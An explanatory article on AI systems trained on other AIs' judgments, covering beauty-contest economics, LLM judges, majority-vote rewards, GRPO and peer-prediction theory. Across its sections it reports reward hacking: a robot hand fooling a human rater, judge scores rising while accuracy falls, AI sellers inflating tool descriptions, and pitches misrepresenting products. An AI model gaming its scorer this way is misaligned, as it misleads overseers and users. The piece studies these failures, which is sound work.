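# AI systems that optimize for other AI systems' judgments instead of the facts

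## What it means for an AI to be scored by other AIs

A Keynesian beauty contest is a game in which players win by choosing whatever the other players choose. The economist John Maynard Keynes used the idea in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) to explain how professional investors behave. He took it from a kind of newspaper competition in which entrants pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the entrant whose picks come closest to the average preferences of everyone who entered. An entrant would do better to pick the faces she expects the others to like than the ones she likes best. Since the others are doing the same, she has to predict their predictions, or in Keynes's words "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". He suspected that some players go several steps further, to the point where beauty matters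 only because people expect one another to start from it.

Keynes gave a version with money. Suppose an investor can buy a share for 25 and believes that its earnings over the years make it worth 30. If she means to keep it, she should buy. If she also believes that the market will price it at 20 in three months, and she plans to sell by then, she should leave it alone. The company is the same in both cases, and only the source of her payoff has changed, from the company's earnings to other traders' opinions. Keynes did not think that markets always work like this. He allowed that some investors do buy on long-term prospects, and he thought it made a great difference to a market whether those investors or the game-players had more influence. (Economists later built a formal model of the contest around that mixture.)

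NPR's *Ranking Cute Animals* (2011) describes a test of the idea on about 12,000 people, who watched videos of a kitten, a slow loris and a baby polar bear. Half picked the animal they found cutest, and half picked the one they thought everyone else would find cutest. The kitten got about half of the votes in the first group and 75.67% in the second. One participant liked the loris best but voted for the kitten because she expected other people to. Anyone who saw only the second group's votes would correctly identify the favourite but greatly overestimate its lead.

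Developers now train and select AI systems on payoffs that depend on other agents' outputs, such as another model's score, agreement with other answers, a place in a ranking, or a price set by other agents' forecasts. The *fundamental* is the fact or quality that people want the system to track, such as whether an answer is correct. The *signal* is another agent's output, used as the target instead. To check whether the two still agree, researchers need *gold labels*, which are trusted verdicts from an answer key, a program, or a careful human.

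### Judges, votes and audiences

In the most common arrangement, one model, called a *judge*, grades another. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, describes a typical example. To teach R1 to be helpful, DeepSeek showed an earlier model, V3, a user's question with two candidate replies and asked which was better. It asked four times, shuffling the order so that V3 could not favour whichever reply came first, then averaged the verdicts and kept only the pairs with a clear gap between them. DeepSeek used the resulting 66,000 pairs to train a reward model, a network that scores replies by how good they are. Those scores, which were based on V3's preferences, became part of R1's reward.

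A developer can also reward agreement instead of using a judge. *TTRL* (2025) has a model answer the same question many times and treats the most frequent answer as if it were correct. Under this *majority-vote reward*, an answer that matches the most frequent one earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. Agreement within a group of models can be rewarded too. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), several models read one another's answers over rounds of debate, and training then moves each model toward the answer that most of them ended on. Of all the ways to score an AI with AIs, rewarding agreement is closest to the newspaper contest, because the most popular answer wins and nothing checks whether it is correct. *TTRL* has one advantage over the contest. Its samples do not see each other, so at the start the majority reflects how the model works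 out the question, not a guess about what the other samples will contain.

Agents also compete for the choices of other agents in markets and audiences. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a market from ten real software tools that are all advertised as providing data from Amazon. An AI seller, instructed only to get selected more often, wrote the description of each tool. AI buyers read the descriptions and picked a tool for each question they had to answer. Tang and colleagues had already run every tool on every product, so they knew which tools could answer which questions. Unlike Keynes's entrants, these buyers gain nothing by agreeing with each other. They need a tool that works, but they can judge each one only by a description of up to 300 characters, written by an agent rewarded only for being chosen.

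### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns a positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it. Over many attempts, the training program adjusts the robot's *policy*, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, so that actions with high rewards become more likely. With a language model, the policy is the model itself and the action is the text it writes.

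A popular way to turn rewards into changes in a language model is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer gets a reward. The program then works out an *advantage* for each answer:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, so each answer is compared with the others in its group rather than with an outside standard. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek used groups of sixteen for R1. If four of the sixteen answers are correct, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7,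 and each wrong answer about −0.6. If all sixteen earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) tries to fix this weakness by making the answers more varied.

GRPO's formula has no term for correctness and uses whatever rewards it is given, so the choice of reward signal matters. Suppose all sixteen answers are wrong and a judge accepts one of them, perhaps because it sounds confident. That answer gets an advantage of almost 4, more than twice what each correct answer got above, because it was the only one to earn a reward. A rare mistake by the judge can therefore push the model strongly toward a wrong answer.

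When the majority answer is right, a majority-vote reward gives every answer in the group the same score an answer key would. This partly explains how *TTRL* could get results close to those of training on the true answers. When ten of the sixteen samples share a wrong answer and the other six are right, the ten get advantages of about 0.8 each and the six about −1.3, so training makes the right answer rarer. Once all sixteen agree, the advantages are zero and learning on that question stops, whether or not the shared answer is right.

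Before developers used AI judges, they scored AI systems with human ratings and answer keys, and they often still do. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which a person watched pairs of short video clips of a robot hand and picked the clip that came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Human ratings are also slow and expensive to collect. Answer keys are cheap and much harder to fool. When DeepSeek trained R1 in mathematics and code, a program compared final answers with the key and ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of this part of the training because it had seen models exploit them. But there is no answer key for a short story or a reply to a worried patient. AI judges let developers extend reinforcement learning to such tasks by scoring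 responses against a written rubric, as Wang, Hao and colleagues explain in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One known limit of these judges, which *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) notes from earlier work, is that they struggle to recognize a correct answer without a reference when they could not have answered the question themselves.

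### When a score loses contact with the facts

A signal can be useful without being the fundamental. The kitten vote identified the favourite, and the average speed of cars is a fair guide to how well traffic is flowing. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows how such a guide can fail when a system is rewarded for it. In its traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars shared the road with human drivers, and the designer wanted short commutes. While the autonomous cars drove much as people do, higher average speed went with shorter commutes. When training rewarded speed itself, that correlation broke down, and commutes ended up longer than under the human-like driving the training started from.

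The explanation applies well beyond traffic. A correlation measured on ordinary behaviour gives a designer no information about behaviour that hardly ever occurred in her data, and optimization moves the policy toward that rare behaviour whenever the signal happens to be high for it. Designers therefore need to know how well a judge agrees with human experts not only on a sample of ordinary answers, but also on the answers that a policy will produce after thousands of updates to raise its score from that judge.

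This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is often shortened to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is too strong as a prediction, because some measures remain useful under considerable optimization, and it doesn't specify which ones or for how long.

That calls for a test one can run. A system has lost contact with reality, in the sense that matters here, when its signal keeps improving while its quality, as gold labels measure it, is flat or falling. Wang and colleagues put nearly the same thing in an equation:

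judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers everything other than quality that raises the judge's score, such as length, flattery, or self-praise. The paper defines reward hacking as training that raises the average bias term without raising average true quality. Under this equation, a biased judge can also do no harm. If the policy never encounters the bias, or has difficulty producing text that triggers it, giving better answers may still be the easiest way to raise the score.

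*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a clear failure in which a small judge's scores for school mathematics rose sharply while accuracy on test questions peaked early, even though the judge had the true answers to compare with. DeepSeek reports a similar divergence in a much larger model, where the reward from a helpfulness reward model rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. DeepSeek therefore limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek evidence is a bit weaker than it looks, because the reward model rated helpfulness and Codeforces measures programming, so the replies may really have become more helpful while the code got worse.

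Laidlaw and colleagues count training as reward hacking only if true quality ends up below that of the policy it started from. Suppose a model starts at 50% accuracy, climbs to 60%, and then falls to 55% while the judge's score keeps rising. Under their definition this is not reward hacking, because 55% is still better than 50%. Under the stricter test above, the system stopped tracking the facts at the 60% peak, and every later step of training did damage. The stricter test is more useful for deciding when to stop training, and their definition is more useful for deciding whether to train on the judge's score at all.

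When ten sellers compete for a fixed number of choices, their average score can't rise, however much effort they put into their descriptions, so the test should instead be whether the choices go to tools that work. In the market that Tang and colleagues built, all five models that played the sellers inflated their descriptions, but with four of them, buyers still mostly chose tools that worked. With the fifth model, the sellers copied one another until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart by their descriptions, and the buyers' success rate on Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%. Picking at random would have succeeded 28% of the time.

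The test requires gold labels, but developers turned to AI judges largely because gold labels were hard to get. Researchers get around this by working on tasks that have an answer key, which they hide from the training process and use only for measurement. This leaves open whether results from mathematics questions carry over to essays or medical advice.

Someone also has to decide which fact the AI judges' scores should track. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained a model to write sales pitches that simulated AI customers would prefer. Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the AI customers' choices were informative about human taste even after a model had trained on them. During training, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose slightly, from 2.28% to 2.60%, according to an AI checker whose accuracy human evaluators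 had confirmed. A company that cares about sales would conclude that the AI customers' choices were still a good signal, but a customer who wants an accurate description of the product would not.

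## Theory: how agents rewarded for matching others use what they know

In Keynes's market, some investors cared about a company's earnings and others about what the next buyer would pay. Morris and Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) gives every agent both motives. Their model shows how much of its own knowledge an agent still uses as matching the others becomes a larger part of its payoff.

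### Two motives and two signals

A large number of agents each choose a number, which the model calls an action. The fundamental is another number, θ, which none of them knows. An agent loses points for the squared distance between its action and θ, and also for the squared distance between its action and everyone else's. The *coordination weight*, r, is the share of the payoff that depends on matching the others. The remaining share, 1 − r, depends on θ. An agent then does best by choosing

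action = (1 − r) × (its estimate of θ) + r × (its estimate of the average action)

Each agent has two pieces of evidence. Everyone sees the same public signal, y, which is θ plus some random noise. Each agent also sees a private signal, x, which is θ plus noise of its own, unrelated to anyone else's. The precision of a signal is one divided by its average squared error. Call the public precision α and the private precision β, and suppose that α = 1 and β = 4, so that the public signal has an average squared error of 1 and each private signal has one of 0.25. An agent's best estimate of θ weights the two signals by their precision:

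estimate of θ = (αy + βx) ÷ (α + β) = 0.2y + 0.8x

To estimate the average action, an agent has to consider how the others use their signals. Suppose they all put a weight w on the private signal and 1 − w on the public one. In a large population the private noise cancels out, so the average private signal is θ itself, and the average action is wθ + (1 − w)y. The agent knows y exactly, but for θ it has to fall back on its own estimate. Putting this into the rule for the best action gives

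action = (1 − r + rw) × (estimate of θ) + r(1 − w)y

The private signal affects this action only through the estimate of θ, where it has a weight of β ÷ (α + β). The agent's own weight on x is therefore (1 − r + rw) × β ÷ (α + β). In equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its behaviour, that weight has to equal w, the weight the others use. Solving for w gives

w = β(1 − r) ÷ (α + β(1 − r))

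When r is zero, the formula gives the ordinary weight of 0.8. When r is above zero, agents act as if their private signals were only 1 − r times as precise as they are. Morris and Shin prove that this is the only equilibrium when r is below 1. The expected squared distance between an agent's action and θ is then (α + β(1 − r)²) ÷ (α + β(1 − r))².

| Coordination weight r | Weight on private signal | Expected squared error of one agent | Expected squared error of the average action |
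|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

An agent with half its payoff depending on agreement (r = 0.5) is barely less accurate than one with none. Most of the loss in accuracy comes as r rises from 0.5 towards 1. The average action loses accuracy much faster, which matters to anyone hoping to correct individual mistakes by pooling many answers. At r = 0, pooling cuts the error from 0.20 to 0.04 because the private errors cancel out. At r = 0.9, it cuts the error only from 0.53 to 0.51, because nearly all of the remaining error is noise in y that every agent has copied.

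No agent has to make a mistake for this to happen. At r = 0.9 each agent could still work out the same estimate of θ as at r = 0, but it has good reason not to act on it. If one agent went back to a weight of 0.8 on its private signal while the others kept theirs unchanged, its squared distance from θ would fall from 0.53 to 0.20, but its squared distance from the average action would rise from 0.02 to 0.42. The agent would lose far more than it gained, because nine-tenths of its payoff depends on its distance from the average action.

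At r = 1 the rule becomes "choose your estimate of the average action", and θ drops out. If everyone copies y, nobody can gain by doing something else. The same is true if everyone adds ten to y, or if everyone chooses 7 whatever the signals are. A majority-vote reward works this way because no part of it depends on the right answer. The theory doesn't predict which convention such a group will settle on, and it allows a group to start with informative answers and keep them.

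The 1 − r part of the payoff is an *anchor*, meaning a part of a reward or training process that depends on the fundamental and not on other agents' signals. Even an anchor of 1% rules out the arbitrary conventions, because the equilibrium is unique whenever r is below 1. But it improves accuracy very little, since the error at r = 0.99 is 0.92, compared with 1 for an agent that ignores its private signal.

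*Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) extends the model to less uniform groups, in which agents each want to match particular neighbours, some more strongly than others. An agent relies more on the public signal if its neighbours have strong coordination motives, because they will rely on it too. The motives of the neighbours' neighbours matter in the same way. How much of its private knowledge an agent uses therefore depends on other agents' motives as well as its own r.

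### When a better public signal does harm

Morris and Shin were mainly interested in whether central banks should publish more information. They judged the group only by how close its actions were to θ, since in their model the points that one agent wins by matching well are points that others lose. More precise private signals always help by this standard. A more precise public signal increases the error if

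α ÷ β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

Improving the public signal reduces its noise, but it also leads agents to rely less on their private signals. The second effect can outweigh the first only if r is above one half and the public signal is imprecise. With β = 4 again and r = 0.75, agents who have no public signal use their private ones, and the expected error is 0.25. Adding a public signal of precision 0.5 raises the error to 0.33. The error falls as the precision increases further, but it doesn't return to 0.25 until the precision reaches 2.

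Many readers took this as a case for central banks to say less. In a comment that reused the original paper's title, *Social Value of Public Information*, Svensson (2006) argued that the model supports the opposite conclusion. The right-hand side of the condition is never more than 1/8, reached at r = 0.75, so a small improvement in the public signal can do harm only if that signal is more than eight times as noisy as one agent's private signal. Svensson thought this extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on collecting data than any trader does, and he cited evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts are more accurate than private ones. He also showed that if a public signal is at least as precise as agents' private signals, they are always better off with it than without it.

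In the worked example α ÷ β is 1/4, so Svensson's point holds and a slightly better public signal would help at any value of r. But Svensson's own algebra shows that the agents would be better off with no public signal if α is less than β(2r − 1), which in the example means any r above 0.625. At r = 0.9 the public signal more than doubles the error, from 0.25 to 0.53.

In a 2006 reply, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions but pointed out that this hurdle can be high when r is close to 1. They also agreed that the dispute was now an empirical one about how good public signals are. Svensson's evidence is about central banks, so it has little bearing on a group whose common information is a rumour or somebody's early guess, while each member has done careful work of its own.

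The reply then dropped the assumption that private errors are unrelated, which doesn't fit a group that shares a mistaken conventional wisdom. Its example has two agents with r = 0.5, whose private signals contain a *shared error* that pushes both of them in the same direction. A central bank has two sources, one free of the shared error and one containing it at twice the strength found in the agents' signals. If the bank publishes its best estimate from both sources, the public signal has a squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 if it publishes only the clean source. The agents nevertheless do worse with the more precise signal (an error of 0.39 against 0.35), because the combined estimate partly repeats a mistake they are already making.

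Svensson answered in a footnote that the bank's source would more naturally contain the shared error at the same strength as the agents' signals, as it would if the bank averaged what agents believed. Publishing the best estimate then helps, and the error falls to 0.20 according to the formula in the reply. Neither side showed which strength is realistic. In both versions, the agents also do better with either public signal than with none, since their private signals alone would give an error of 0.5. The example is therefore a reason for caution about where a public signal comes from, but it doesn't support publishing nothing.

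Shared error is probably the part of this theory that matters most for AI. Copies of one base model share the same training, so their separate attempts at a question may well contain the same mistakes. If each copy can also guess which answer the other copies will find natural, that answer works much like a public signal. This is an analogy with the economists' model, and its fit depends on the models and the task. There is some evidence for one part of the analogy. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) had language models play coordination games and found that most of them agreed more often when they believed the other player was a copy of themselves. They also agreed less often in games that rewarded being different, so they could use their similarity either to match or to differ.

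The harm result also depends on agreement having no value of its own. Hüning and Meub (2016), in *Optimal Public Information Dissemination*, recount an objection by the economist Michael Woodford, who showed in 2005 that the result fails if coordination itself is one of society's aims. Programs that exchange files benefit from sharing a format even if another format would have been slightly better, but agreement among models grading a proof has no such value.

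### Why forecasts of forecasts drift toward public information

Suppose the public signal is 0 and an agent's private signal is 10, with the same precisions as before. The agent's estimate of θ is 8. It expects the others' private signals to average about 8, and it knows they will all adjust their estimates toward the public signal, so it expects their average estimate to be 0.8 × 8, or 6.4. If it has to guess what the others think the average estimate is, it gets 0.8 × 6.4, or 5.12. Each further layer of forecasts about others' forecasts multiplies the number by 0.8, so after ten layers it is less than 1.

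*Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) shows that, in general, after n rounds of averaging, the weight on the fundamental is (β ÷ (α + β))ⁿ and the remaining weight is on the public signal. A single person's forecasts don't drift like this, because if she expects to believe tomorrow that a share is worth 30, she should already believe it today. This rule fails for the average opinion of a group because its members have different information, and each can be sure the others know something only if it is public.

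This also drives the equilibrium in the first model. An agent's best action is a weighted average of all these layers, starting with its own estimate of θ, then its estimate of the average estimate, and so on. Each layer has r times the weight of the one before. A high r therefore gives a lot of weight to the deep layers, where private information has almost disappeared.

Allen and colleagues modeled the layers in a market. An asset pays θ on a final date, but each generation of traders buys on one date and has to sell on the next, like Keynes's investor who plans to sell in three months. Today's price therefore depends on the average forecast of tomorrow's price, which depends on the average forecast of the price after that. On every date except the last trading date, the price is on average further from θ than the traders' average opinion of θ. The price also adjusts slowly when the fundamental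 changes.

In this market the drift is weaker than the formula implies, because traders can infer some of what earlier traders knew from past prices. The formula holds exactly only in the limit where traders are so averse to risk that they hardly act on their information and prices carry none of it. Allen and colleagues also solved a version with two trading dates in which the same traders stay until the asset pays out. When supply was very noisy, the first price's extra pull toward public information disappeared. These traders had the same kind of information as the short-lived ones, but their payoff depended on θ instead of on the next buyer.

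### How people play

A guessing game can show how many steps of reasoning a person takes. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gave language models a version in which 18 players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. Economists call someone who reasons this far a level-1 player. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33 and therefore picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. Continuing this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0.

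*Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2015) concludes that human choices in such games tend to cluster around level 2, citing Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments and several later ones.

*Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information*, an earlier experiment by Cornand and Heinemann (2010), tested the Morris–Shin model directly. It put 288 subjects into pairs, with a hidden number for each pair. Each subject saw a public signal, shared with their partner, and an equally precise private signal. When subjects were paid only for accuracy, they gave the signals about equal weight, as they should. At r = 0.5, the theory predicts a weight of 0.33 on the private signal, but group averages were between 0.42 and 0.48. At r = 1, subjects could have matched each other perfectly by copying the public signal, but they still gave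 the private one a weight of 0.18 to 0.33. They shifted toward public information as r rose, but by less than the theory predicts.

Limited reasoning would explain this. In the Morris–Shin game, a level-1 player makes its best estimate of θ and ignores the fact that others have seen the same public signal. A level-2 player chooses the best response to a population of level-1 players. In the worked example at r = 0.9, the weight on the private signal is 0.80 for a level-1 player, 0.66 for a level-2 player and 0.29 in equilibrium. A population of level-2 players would have an expected error of 0.23, less than half the equilibrium error of 0.53. Cornand and Heinemann prove that a more precise public signal never does harm in this model if nobody reasons beyond level 2; it can do harm once players reason at level 3.

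That proof assumes that people weigh evidence correctly before they start thinking about each other, and they may not. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2015), in *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests*, varied the quality of the public signal for 108 subjects. At r = 0.85, subjects gave the public signal a weight of 0.86 when it was more precise than the private one, below the predicted 0.98. When it was less precise, they gave it 0.61, above the predicted 0.41. Much of that excess was unrelated to coordination, because even when subjects only had to estimate the hidden number, they gave the poor public signal a weight of 0.36, and the right weight was about 0.10. Since poor public signals are the ones that do harm in the Morris–Shin model, people's limited reasoning gives less protection than the earlier experiment suggested.

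It may give even less for AI systems. In the 2010 experiment, subjects played 20 or 30 rounds at r = 0.5 without moving any closer to the equilibrium. A policy trained by reinforcement learning doesn't have to reason about other agents to reach it. If relying a little more on public information earns a little more reward, each update can increase that reliance. As the other agents do the same, the reward for relying on public information grows.

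## Theory: paying for agreement, and how many checks against the truth are needed

The agents in the Morris–Shin model take their payoffs as given. A developer can choose the payoffs, so she may hope to find a formula that rewards honest reports even without an answer key. *Peer prediction* is a family of formulas that pay an agent based on how its report compares with other agents' reports. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the first peer-prediction formula in which honesty is an equilibrium. Most of the theory is about people, and a common example is a large class in which students grade each other's essays. The teacher wants the students to read carefully and report what they find, but she can't grade every essay herself.

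### Paying graders who agree

The simplest formula, output agreement, pairs two graders of the same essay and pays each of them 1 if their reports match and 0 if they don't. Suppose half of the essays are good and careful graders agree with each other 80% of the time. A grader who finds an essay good can expect her partner to call it good with probability 0.8, so an honest report earns her 0.8 on average and a false one 0.2. As long as the other graders are careful and honest, she earns the most by being honest too.

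But if everyone reports "good" without reading anything, every pair matches, every grader earns 1, and nobody can gain by starting to read. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, explain why peer prediction always allows *uninformative equilibria*, in which the reports carry no information about the essays. If nobody else's report depends on what the essay says, reading it can't help a grader match the other reports. The arbitrary conventions at r = 1 in the Morris–Shin model arise for the same reason. A majority-vote reward is also output agreement, among a model's own samples.

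Under output agreement, graders can even earn less by being honest when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose 90% of essays are good and each careful grader is right 89% of the time. If one grader finds an essay bad, it is still slightly more likely to be good than bad. Her partner will probably call it good, so she can expect to earn more by doing the same. A formula called peer truth serum fixes this by dividing the payment for a match by how common the matching report is. In this class, a match on "bad" would pay about four times as much as a match on "good", so she would again expect to earn more by reporting honestly.

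Another correction deals with graders who always say "good". Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed it in 2013 for two possible grades, and Victor Shnayder and colleagues later extended it to more:

score = (1 for a match, 0 otherwise) − agreement expected by chance

To work out the second term, the teacher looks at essays that only one of the two partners graded. For each possible grade, she multiplies the share of the first partner's essays that received it by the share of the second partner's, then adds up the products. Two graders who always say "good" would match by chance every time, so each earns 1 − 1 = 0. Careful graders who call half of the essays good would match by chance half of the time, so they earn 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average, which means honest grading now earns more than calling every essay "good".

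### Agreeing on the length of an essay

This correction works only if the graders have nothing else to agree on. Gao and colleagues point out that a student can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. The graders could, for example, all agree by calling the longer half of the essays good and the shorter half bad.

| What all the graders do | Share of matches | Expected by chance | Corrected score |
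|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully and report honestly | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Always say "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Say "good" if the essay is long | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When graders report on length, their reports are varied and match perfectly. The formula rewards both properties, so it rewards reports about length more than reports about quality, even before counting the effort of reading.

Gao and colleagues' first theorem shows that no formula can rule this out if it uses only the agents' reports, works for any group of three or more, and doesn't require the designer to know the statistics of the agents' observations in advance. For any such formula, there is a setting in which honesty is not the best-paid equilibrium for everyone. The proof swaps two labels. Suppose, for example, that graders could honestly report either of two features of essays in equilibrium, and that reports about the first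 pay at least as well as reports about the second. In some class, the first feature will be length and the second will be quality. Because the formula depends only on the reports, it pays the same amounts as before, so reports about quality don't pay more than reports about length.

The second theorem adds the assumption that seeing quality takes effort and seeing length takes none. There is then a setting in which every grader is strictly better off reporting length. It is enough for the two features to have the same statistical pattern, because the formula then pays equally for both and reporting length saves the effort.

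These theorems show that a formula can't guarantee that honest reports earn the most, but in a particular class they still may, for instance if graders disagree about which essays look impressive. The evidence on how people behave is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite three experiments in which people reported honestly and one, from 2014, in which they colluded on uninformative reports.

### Constant pay and occasional checks

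The teacher can get around the theorems if she has some gold labels. In a *spot check*, she picks a report at random and compares it with a trusted grade, such as one from a teaching assistant. For the reports she doesn't check, she could set the payment by peer prediction, which seems a good way to get more out of a few checks, or she could pay the same amount for each.

With constant pay, other students' reports have no effect on a grader's earnings. Let p be the share of reports that the teacher checks. The constant amount is the same for careful and careless graders, so it cancels out, and careful reading is worthwhile if

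p × (careful match rate − careless match rate) > cost of reading

Both match rates here measure agreement with the gold label, and a match pays 1. If p is high enough, careful honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other graders do.

Suppose that careful reports match both peers and the gold label 80% of the time, and that each takes effort equivalent to 0.06 in pay. Reports based on length match peers every time but the gold label only 50% of the time. With constant pay, the teacher has to check more than 0.06 ÷ 0.3, or 20%, of the reports.

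Now suppose she pays for output agreement on the reports she doesn't check. A grader's average earnings are

everyone careful: 0.8p + 0.8(1 − p) − 0.06 = 0.74

everyone using length: 0.5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − 0.5p

Careful reading pays better only if she checks more than 52% of reports. The payments for agreement favour length, so the checks have to offset both those payments and the cost of reading. Even if reading cost nothing, the hybrid scheme would need checks on more than 40% of reports, while with constant pay any checking would be enough. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't help, because it takes 0.5 from both kinds of report.

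Gao and colleagues prove that the hybrid never needs fewer checks than constant pay if, with no checks and no cost of effort, agreeing on the low-effort signal is an equilibrium that pays everyone more than honesty. They also show that every formula they knew of in the class covered by their theorems meets this condition if the low-effort signal is equally likely to be any of the possible grades. For formulas that also ask agents to predict one another's reports, they need a further assumption about how the formula scores those predictions. Constant pay had already been used in practice, in a peer-grading system that Wright and Leyton-Brown helped to run over three years of a large class.

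The comparison depends on the teacher's goal. Honesty becomes the better-paid equilibrium at a checking rate of 52%. If she only wants honesty to be *an* equilibrium, the hybrid needs no checks, because a grader with careful peers earns 0.74 by reading and only 0.5 by grading on length. If she wants to rule out grading on length as an equilibrium, she has to check more than 70%. Peer prediction is therefore much more attractive for a group that starts out honest and has no easy way to switch together to another convention.

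Fewer checks can also be enough if their frequency depends on the report. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, prove this for two possible grades, in a model that pays graders only when a check confirms their report. The best scheme sets each student's chance of a check by her own report alone, and it sometimes leaves a student unchecked even though the assistant has already graded the essay. For example, suppose 70% of essays are good, graders and assistants are each right 90% of the time, and effort again costs 0.06. To make careful honesty the best strategy, a single checking rate has to be at least 37.5%, but checking 16% of "good" reports and 30% of "bad" ones is also enough. The rate is lower for "good" reports because a lazy grader would be tempted to say "good" every time, and fewer checks give her fewer chances to be paid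 for it.

### When peer prediction saves checks

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is much more favourable to peer prediction. It rates a formula by the share of items that a pure spot-checking scheme would have to check to motivate workers equally well. This share, the formula's equivalence, ranges from 0 (no better than paying at random) to 1 (as good as checking every item).

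In the simulation, 50 workers labelled 500 items, each with four possible labels. Each item went to five workers, and the error rates for a worker at full effort came from a real crowdsourcing dataset. Workers chose an effort level from 0 to 1 and earned more for each colleague whose score they beat. At an effort level of 0.6, output agreement and peer truth serum did better than spot-checking 60% of the items. A version of the chance-corrected formula did slightly worse than spot-checking 50%, though it improved when each worker had more items. All the formulas did badly when everyone's effort was low, because comparing a worker with a careless peer produces mostly noise.

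Xu and colleagues trace the disagreement to three differences, including their use of a tournament, where Gao and colleagues added up separate payments for each item, and their adjustment of payment sizes to suit each scheme. Payment size matters a lot because larger rewards for passing a check can make up for checking less often. In the essay example, if a match with the gold label paid 10 instead of 1, constant pay would need checks on 2% of reports and the hybrid on about 8%, a smaller gap than when a match pays 1.

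The third and most important difference is that a worker in the simulation who makes no effort picks a label at random, independently of everyone else. Lazy workers therefore have nothing to agree on and comparing their reports exposes them, whereas lazy graders in the essay example agree perfectly. Xu and colleagues complain that Gao and colleagues' theorem assumes from the start that peer prediction is worthless, but they concede that signals that take little effort to observe may be a very strong objection in practice. They give the example of people who label a chatbot's answers. These labellers can judge whether an answer sounds authoritative much more easily than whether it is true, so paying them to agree could encourage fabricated answers.

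Language models seem to share some irrelevant signals. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) showed models strings of 32 random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. The strings gave no reason to prefer any answer, but some pairs of different models still agreed more than chance would predict, with correlations of up to 0.35. In a class with two grades, that correlation would mean matching about 68% of the time. In the essay example, an easy signal starts to earn more reward than careful reading at 74%, so honest grading would still earn more without any checks. But nobody had rewarded these models for agreeing, and random characters offer much less to coordinate on than a real essay does, so training on agreement might well raise the correlation.

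Models can also report honestly and still make the same mistake. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models failed the same problem in a mathematics benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Peer prediction can't correct such shared errors, even in the honest equilibrium, because it only gives agents an incentive to report what they believe.

### Peer prediction for language models

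Researchers have started to apply these formulas to AI systems anyway. Jiang et al. (2026), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, score the sources behind an AI-written summary by comparing their positions on many separate claims, then drop the unreliable sources and rewrite the summary. They report that this makes the summaries more accurate.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train the models themselves. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, which they call the expert, tries to predict one model's answer (the target) with and without seeing another's (the source). The source earns

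score = log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.2 before reading the source's answer and 0.4 afterward, the source gets a score of log 2, or about 0.69. A source that misleads the expert gets a negative score. The expert doesn't have to know whether either answer is right.

The idea is that a well-informed agent can anticipate a less informed one's mistakes, but not the other way round. In slides on the work, Qiu and colleagues give the example of a circle of radius 1 rolling once around a circle of radius 3. The smaller circle turns four times, but the obvious answer is three. Someone who understands why it is four can easily guess that others will say three, while someone who believes it is three has no reason to expect anyone to say four.

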